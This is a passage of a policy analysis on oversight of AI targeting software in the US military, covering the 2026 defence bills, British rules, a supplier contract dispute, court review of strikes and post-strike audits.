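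As far as outsiders can tell, the official's statement is accurate for Maven, because a person orders each attack. It fits less well with air defences such as Patriot, which can engage incoming missiles automatically, unless the official did not count their software as AI. The statement also describes current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and the April doctrine anticipates systems that would work differently.

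### Before, during and after a strike

The table shows when each control acts and whether it could stop software from putting a school on a target list.

| Control | When it acts | Could it catch the school? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Before a weapon is developed and fielded | No, because the software is not a weapon | 2023 rules; rewrite unconfirmed |
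| Operational testing | Before fielding, with later monitoring | Only if testers try the tool on outdated files | Large budget cut proposed |
| Targeting doctrine | Before and during | Yes, if staff have time to follow it | Revised in April |
| Military lawyers | Mostly before | Yes, if they see more than the target file | Two chief lawyers removed in 2025 |
| Civilian-harm staff and red teams | Before | Yes, this is their job | About a tenth of the staff left |
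| Officer who approves the strike | Just before and during | Only if the screen or a recent image shows it | Promised for "critical operational decisions" |
| Harm assessments and database | After | No, but they could prevent the next mistake | Database unfunded |
| Inspector general | After | No | Recommendations unresolved |

Checks before a strike have the best chance of catching an outdated target file, but they require people with time to look. During the strike, an officer can call off the attack, but only after noticing something missing from the file. Assessments after the strike help future planners if someone records the cause of the error and corrects the database.

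### The British rules

Britain regulates military AI more broadly. In a June 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is about as vague as the American one, and the ministry said it could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. Unlike the Pentagon, the ministry has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt one.

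The bigger difference is in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the ministry issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defence, including software that only gives advice. Teams must assess the ethical risks of a system throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A British version of Maven would therefore need a risk assessment even though it is not a weapon. Article 36 also binds Britain, so its lawyers must consider whether such a tool is a means of warfare.

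These controls act mainly before a strike, and there is little public evidence of how well they work. The policy may also be changing. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, reports in a single line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might let AI choose targets in war, but this is too little to establish what the ministry is considering.

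Britain's record of accounting for civilian deaths after strikes is a poor model for the Pentagon. British aircraft used more than 4,000 bombs and missiles against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and for years the Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death. Airwars and other monitoring groups found that figure implausible. The Pentagon has acknowledged well over a thousand civilian deaths from the wider coalition's attacks, partly because its staff investigated more of the reports of civilian harm.

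## Records of outside oversight: Congress, courts and suppliers

A defence secretary can rewrite most of the Pentagon's controls on targeting software without asking anyone outside the executive branch. Congress can make those controls harder to change by putting them into law. In 2026 both chambers tried to do this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. That year the Pentagon also had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers over whether a company may limit how the military uses its model.

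### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The committee says in its summary that the bill would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law. The main provision, section 1647, covers AI used in targeting as well as weapons, so it could apply to software like Maven, which mostly falls outside Directive 3000.09.

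Section 1647 would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security, this means they can supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates. The definition suits a weapon better than a planning tool like Maven. Because Maven uses no force itself, an officer could have full power to stop a missile and still know little about why Maven proposed the target.

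The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers, according to how much human judgment they need to limit the danger to its own personnel and to civilians. It would review each system for risks to people and objects that are not targets, first at the design stage and again before fielding it. Testers would have to try each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Staff would learn to question and override the systems' output.

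Liang reports that systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An investigator asking how a school got onto a target list could then consult these records and not rely only on the officers' memories.

The bill would prohibit the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also ban certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could not waive these bans. Section 1653 separately requires the secretary to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

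### The House version

The House left more to the Pentagon. Section 1502 of its bill would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. MeriTalk says the programme is meant to identify, track and fix problems at every stage from development to operation.

Section 1524 would require a new edition of Directive 3000.09 that also applies to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. That wording plainly covers Maven. The new edition would have to address human responsibility and intervention, audits, testing and training, and it would sort systems into categories. But the Pentagon would decide what each requirement meant, and it was already rewriting the directive on President Trump's orders.

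A bill that combined the House's definition with the Senate's requirements would be stronger than either version. The House definition clearly covers decision-support tools, and the Senate requirements give the Pentagon less room to satisfy the law with general principles.

### What Gillibrand's bill would prohibit

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 2 June. It is the only known Senate proposal that would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

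| Use of AI | Treatment in S. 4656 |
|---|---|
| Selecting targets for nuclear weapons | Banned |
| Executing a nuclear launch or detonation | Banned |
| Recommending targets for lethal conventional strikes | Allowed with senior approval and notice to Congress |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with exceptions such as supervised defence of bases and ships against incoming attacks |
| Nuclear early warning | Not banned; the defence secretary could require approval |

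Section 6 bans the use of AI to select nuclear targets and gives the secretary no power to waive the ban. Yet section 3 lists this among the "high-consequence" uses that need a senior official's approval, which suggests that an official could approve it. The natural reading is that approval under section 3 could not authorise what section 6 prohibits. The listing would matter if Congress removed the ban but kept section 3.

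Gillibrand's bill does not define "selection", so the Pentagon could argue that a person selects the target whenever an analyst approves the software's suggestion. It could also argue that people are still selecting the targets when a tool assigns warheads to targets they have already chosen. Without a definition, the bill's ban would probably stop a tool from drawing up a nuclear target list by itself, but not from influencing one.

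For conventional targeting, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or someone more senior would have to approve the tool in writing before its first operational use. The official would need to see that the Pentagon had tested it realistically, completed a legal review, and documented its intended targets and known failures. The tool would also need logs that investigators could use.

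The Pentagon would notify the armed services committees of Congress at least 15 days before first using a category of tool. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours afterwards. Neither the approval nor the notice applies to individual strikes, so Congress would not hear about each list that approved target-recommendation software produced.

Section 4 is more relevant to the daily work of a targeting cell. It says the person accountable for a tool must have the authority and "practical ability" to pause or override it, and access to the information behind its important recommendations. It requires that access only "to the extent technically feasible", so the bill might still allow a model that nobody can explain. The bill sets no minimum time for a decision.

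### The other Senate proposals

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the bill that became most of section 1647. Four other proposals contain ideas that would help a reviewer in different ways:

- Adam Schiff would require tests with realistic numbers of civilians present, and a named commander answerable for each attack or class of attacks.
- Elissa Slotkin would let the secretary waive her ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but only for systems that make no more errors than trained people do.
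- Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and would protect its civilian-harm office in law.
- Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether staff lose their skills as they come to rely on AI. The Senate committee included this in its bill.

Just Security found that none of the proposals systematically requires an assessment of an AI system's potential harm to civilians before forces deploy it. None deals with the pace of AI-assisted attacks, so a commander could meet every requirement about human judgment and still give a reviewer hundreds of targets to approve in a day.

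### Where the final bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk reports 219 to 206. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's bill because of the Iran war and the size of the defence budget. The motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

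Committee staff began merging the two texts in September anyway. In mid-November, lawyers at Holland & Knight still thought a final bill would probably become law, but expected no floor votes before December (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that the bill and the defence budget would "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That ties the AI rules to the much larger argument over the budget.

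On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members were still pressing to add limits on chip exports to the bill. The negotiators had apparently not published an agreed text by then, so none of the AI provisions was law. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027, the bills lapse. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November and have promised closer oversight of AI, would then have to start again.

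### Three hundred targets and one border

Suppose commanders ask a tool how to shut down an enemy's air bases, and it proposes 300 targets. One is a power station in a neighbouring country that has stayed out of the war. The tool chose it because the station exports electricity to the bases. Its coordinates are correct, but the screen does not show the border.

| Rule | When it acts | Would it catch the power station? |
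|---|---|---|
| Senate section 1647: testing | Before fielding | Only if testers tried a plan near a border |
| Senate section 1647: human responsibility | At approval | Only if the officer notices where it is |
| Senate section 1647: records and repository | Afterwards | No, but they could explain the error |
| Senate section 1653: chain of command | At approval and afterwards | No, but it identifies who is responsible |
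| House section 1502: incident reports | Afterwards | No, but they could prevent a repeat |
| House section 1524: new directive | Depends on the new text | Only if the Pentagon limits where tools may propose targets |
| S. 4656: senior approval | Before fielding | Only if the approval names permitted countries and the software enforces it |
| S. 4656: notice to Congress | Before first use | No, because it describes the category of tool |

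None of the bills contains a simple rule against proposing targets in an uninvolved country. Existing doctrine on discarding targets in countries where forces have no authority to attack is the rule most likely to exclude the power station. The bills would help mainly by giving testers a reason to check that software applies this doctrine to every set of coordinates.

If the officer does notice the border, deleting the target is not enough, because the same tool may propose another power station tomorrow. Under the Senate bill, the incident should count as a near miss, but someone would have to report it during a busy day of planning.

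The bills differ most if the 300 targets are for nuclear weapons. S. 4656 would forbid the tool from selecting any of them. The Senate committee's ban covers only the decision to launch, so it would allow the tool to select them.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

Companies that supply AI models can also set limits through their contracts. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang notes that the order also implied a review of the Pentagon's own earlier restraints.

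Such a contract would still not permit an unlawful attack. But the Pentagon's lawyers decide what is lawful. A supplier usually cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it would learn that its model had proposed a strike on a neutral power station only if someone told it.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to accept contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products an enemy could sabotage or use for spying. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic in February and March unprecedented.

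Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Judges can resolve such a case by deciding whether officials followed procurement law and whether they punished a company for its opinions, so a ruling for either side could leave open the question of who should set the limits on military AI.

Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped the 300-target list. An officer approves each of those targets, so the attack is not fully autonomous.

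### Should a supplier set limits?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their models. A developer may have seen a model fail thousands of times in testing, while the Pentagon's independent testing office faces deep cuts. A company is generally free to decline a sale, and the government can buy from someone else. Contracts can also change quickly, whereas Congress spent the second half of 2026 debating a single bill.

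One argument against oversight by suppliers is that voters elect the president and Congress but not the heads of AI companies. A supplier that could withdraw its model during a war would have power over the people fighting it. If each company set different terms, a targeting cell using models from three companies would have to follow three sets of rules. A supplier's refusal may also achieve little, since a competitor can take the contract, as OpenAI did.

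Suppliers also have commercial interests. Dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. A company may refuse one use of its model on principle while lobbying Congress for looser rules on another.

The strength of a company's case for limiting military use of its model depends on its reasons. If its tests show that the model confuses tractors with missile launchers, the company should be able to refuse to sell it for finding launchers, or at least insist on a warning. The case for restricting an elected government's forces is much weaker if executives dislike a particular war. A company could want a limit on fully autonomous weapons for either kind of reason.

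Congress could remove much of the conflict by writing such limits into law. The Senate committee's proposed bans partly overlap with Anthropic's safeguards, though the wording differs. If Congress enacted them, the banned uses would no longer be lawful, so "any lawful use" would exclude them for every supplier.

Suppliers could also provide information without having a veto. Under S. 4656, makers of the most important models would have to report theft or tampering to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. A company that found that its model often ignored borders would probably have to report the problem.

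That route to Congress may be narrowing. In late 2026 President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asked about their government work, and to coordinate their answers with the White House, according to Defense Daily. This could simply keep replies consistent and protect secrets, but it could also discourage a supplier from telling a committee about a fault that would embarrass the administration.

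Some of the same companies have agreed to outside audits. Signatories of the administration's AI accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor "model safety", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced controls include checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, but nothing in the announcement concerns targeting.

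### Why judges rarely review a target

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, although the United States was not at war with the country. President Clinton linked the plant to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners sued, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case without deciding whether Clinton was right. The judges relied on the political question doctrine, holding that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the president and Congress.

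In 2017 the same court dismissed a case over a drone strike in Yemen that had killed a preacher and a policeman. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the president if judges would not.

Plaintiffs face other obstacles even when judges are willing to hear a case. Someone who sues to stop a strike has to show that they are in danger of one, which is hard because target lists are secret. After a strike, American law bars most damages claims that arise from combat in wartime or from events in a foreign country. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret.

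Suppliers share some of this protection. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air defence system. In 1992, a federal appeals court in California ruled that courts could hear the case, but dismissed all the claims because they arose from combat. Families of people killed in an AI-assisted strike would probably face the same objection if they sued the software's maker.

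Judges have good reasons to stay out of targeting decisions during a battle. They lack access to intelligence, military training and time, and a judge reading 300 target files overnight would probably be a worse reviewer than an experienced analyst. These reasons carry less weight years later, when nobody's safety depends on a quick answer.

Israel's Supreme Court has been more willing to review the use of force. In 2006 it ruled on the government's policy of killing suspected militants, setting conditions rather than banning it. The conditions included reliable information about the target and an independent investigation afterwards. If the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza are correct, the ruling did not ensure careful checks in a later and much larger war.

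### Records, audits and inquiries

Courts have done more to make targeting records public than to rule on targets. The New York Times used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, and published its findings in 2021. Those findings were part of the press coverage that led to the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan. The sworn statement about Maven and 2,000 targets in Iran came from a lawsuit about air pollution.

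Disclosure helps only if the records exist. Just Security criticizes the Senate proposals for giving little guidance on which records the Pentagon must keep. For an AI-assisted strike, investigators would need the software version, the date of each piece of intelligence, how long each reviewer spent and any warnings shown on the screen. They would also need the options the tool discarded, because a safer target may have been among them.

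Auditors with security clearances could check some of these files during a war. If they re-examined 30 of the 300 targets, chosen at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of picking the neutral power station. If 15 of the targets had a similar fault, the chance of finding at least one would be about 80 percent. A sample of this size is likely to catch a recurring fault, but reliably finding a single mistake requires checking every target.

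An inquiry can also question the people involved and look beyond the final decision. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. An independent Dutch commission found that the country's forces had depended on their allies' intelligence and knew too little themselves about the people living nearby. Testing the bombs or the aircraft would not have revealed that weakness. But the commission reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the attack and too late to help the planners of that air campaign.
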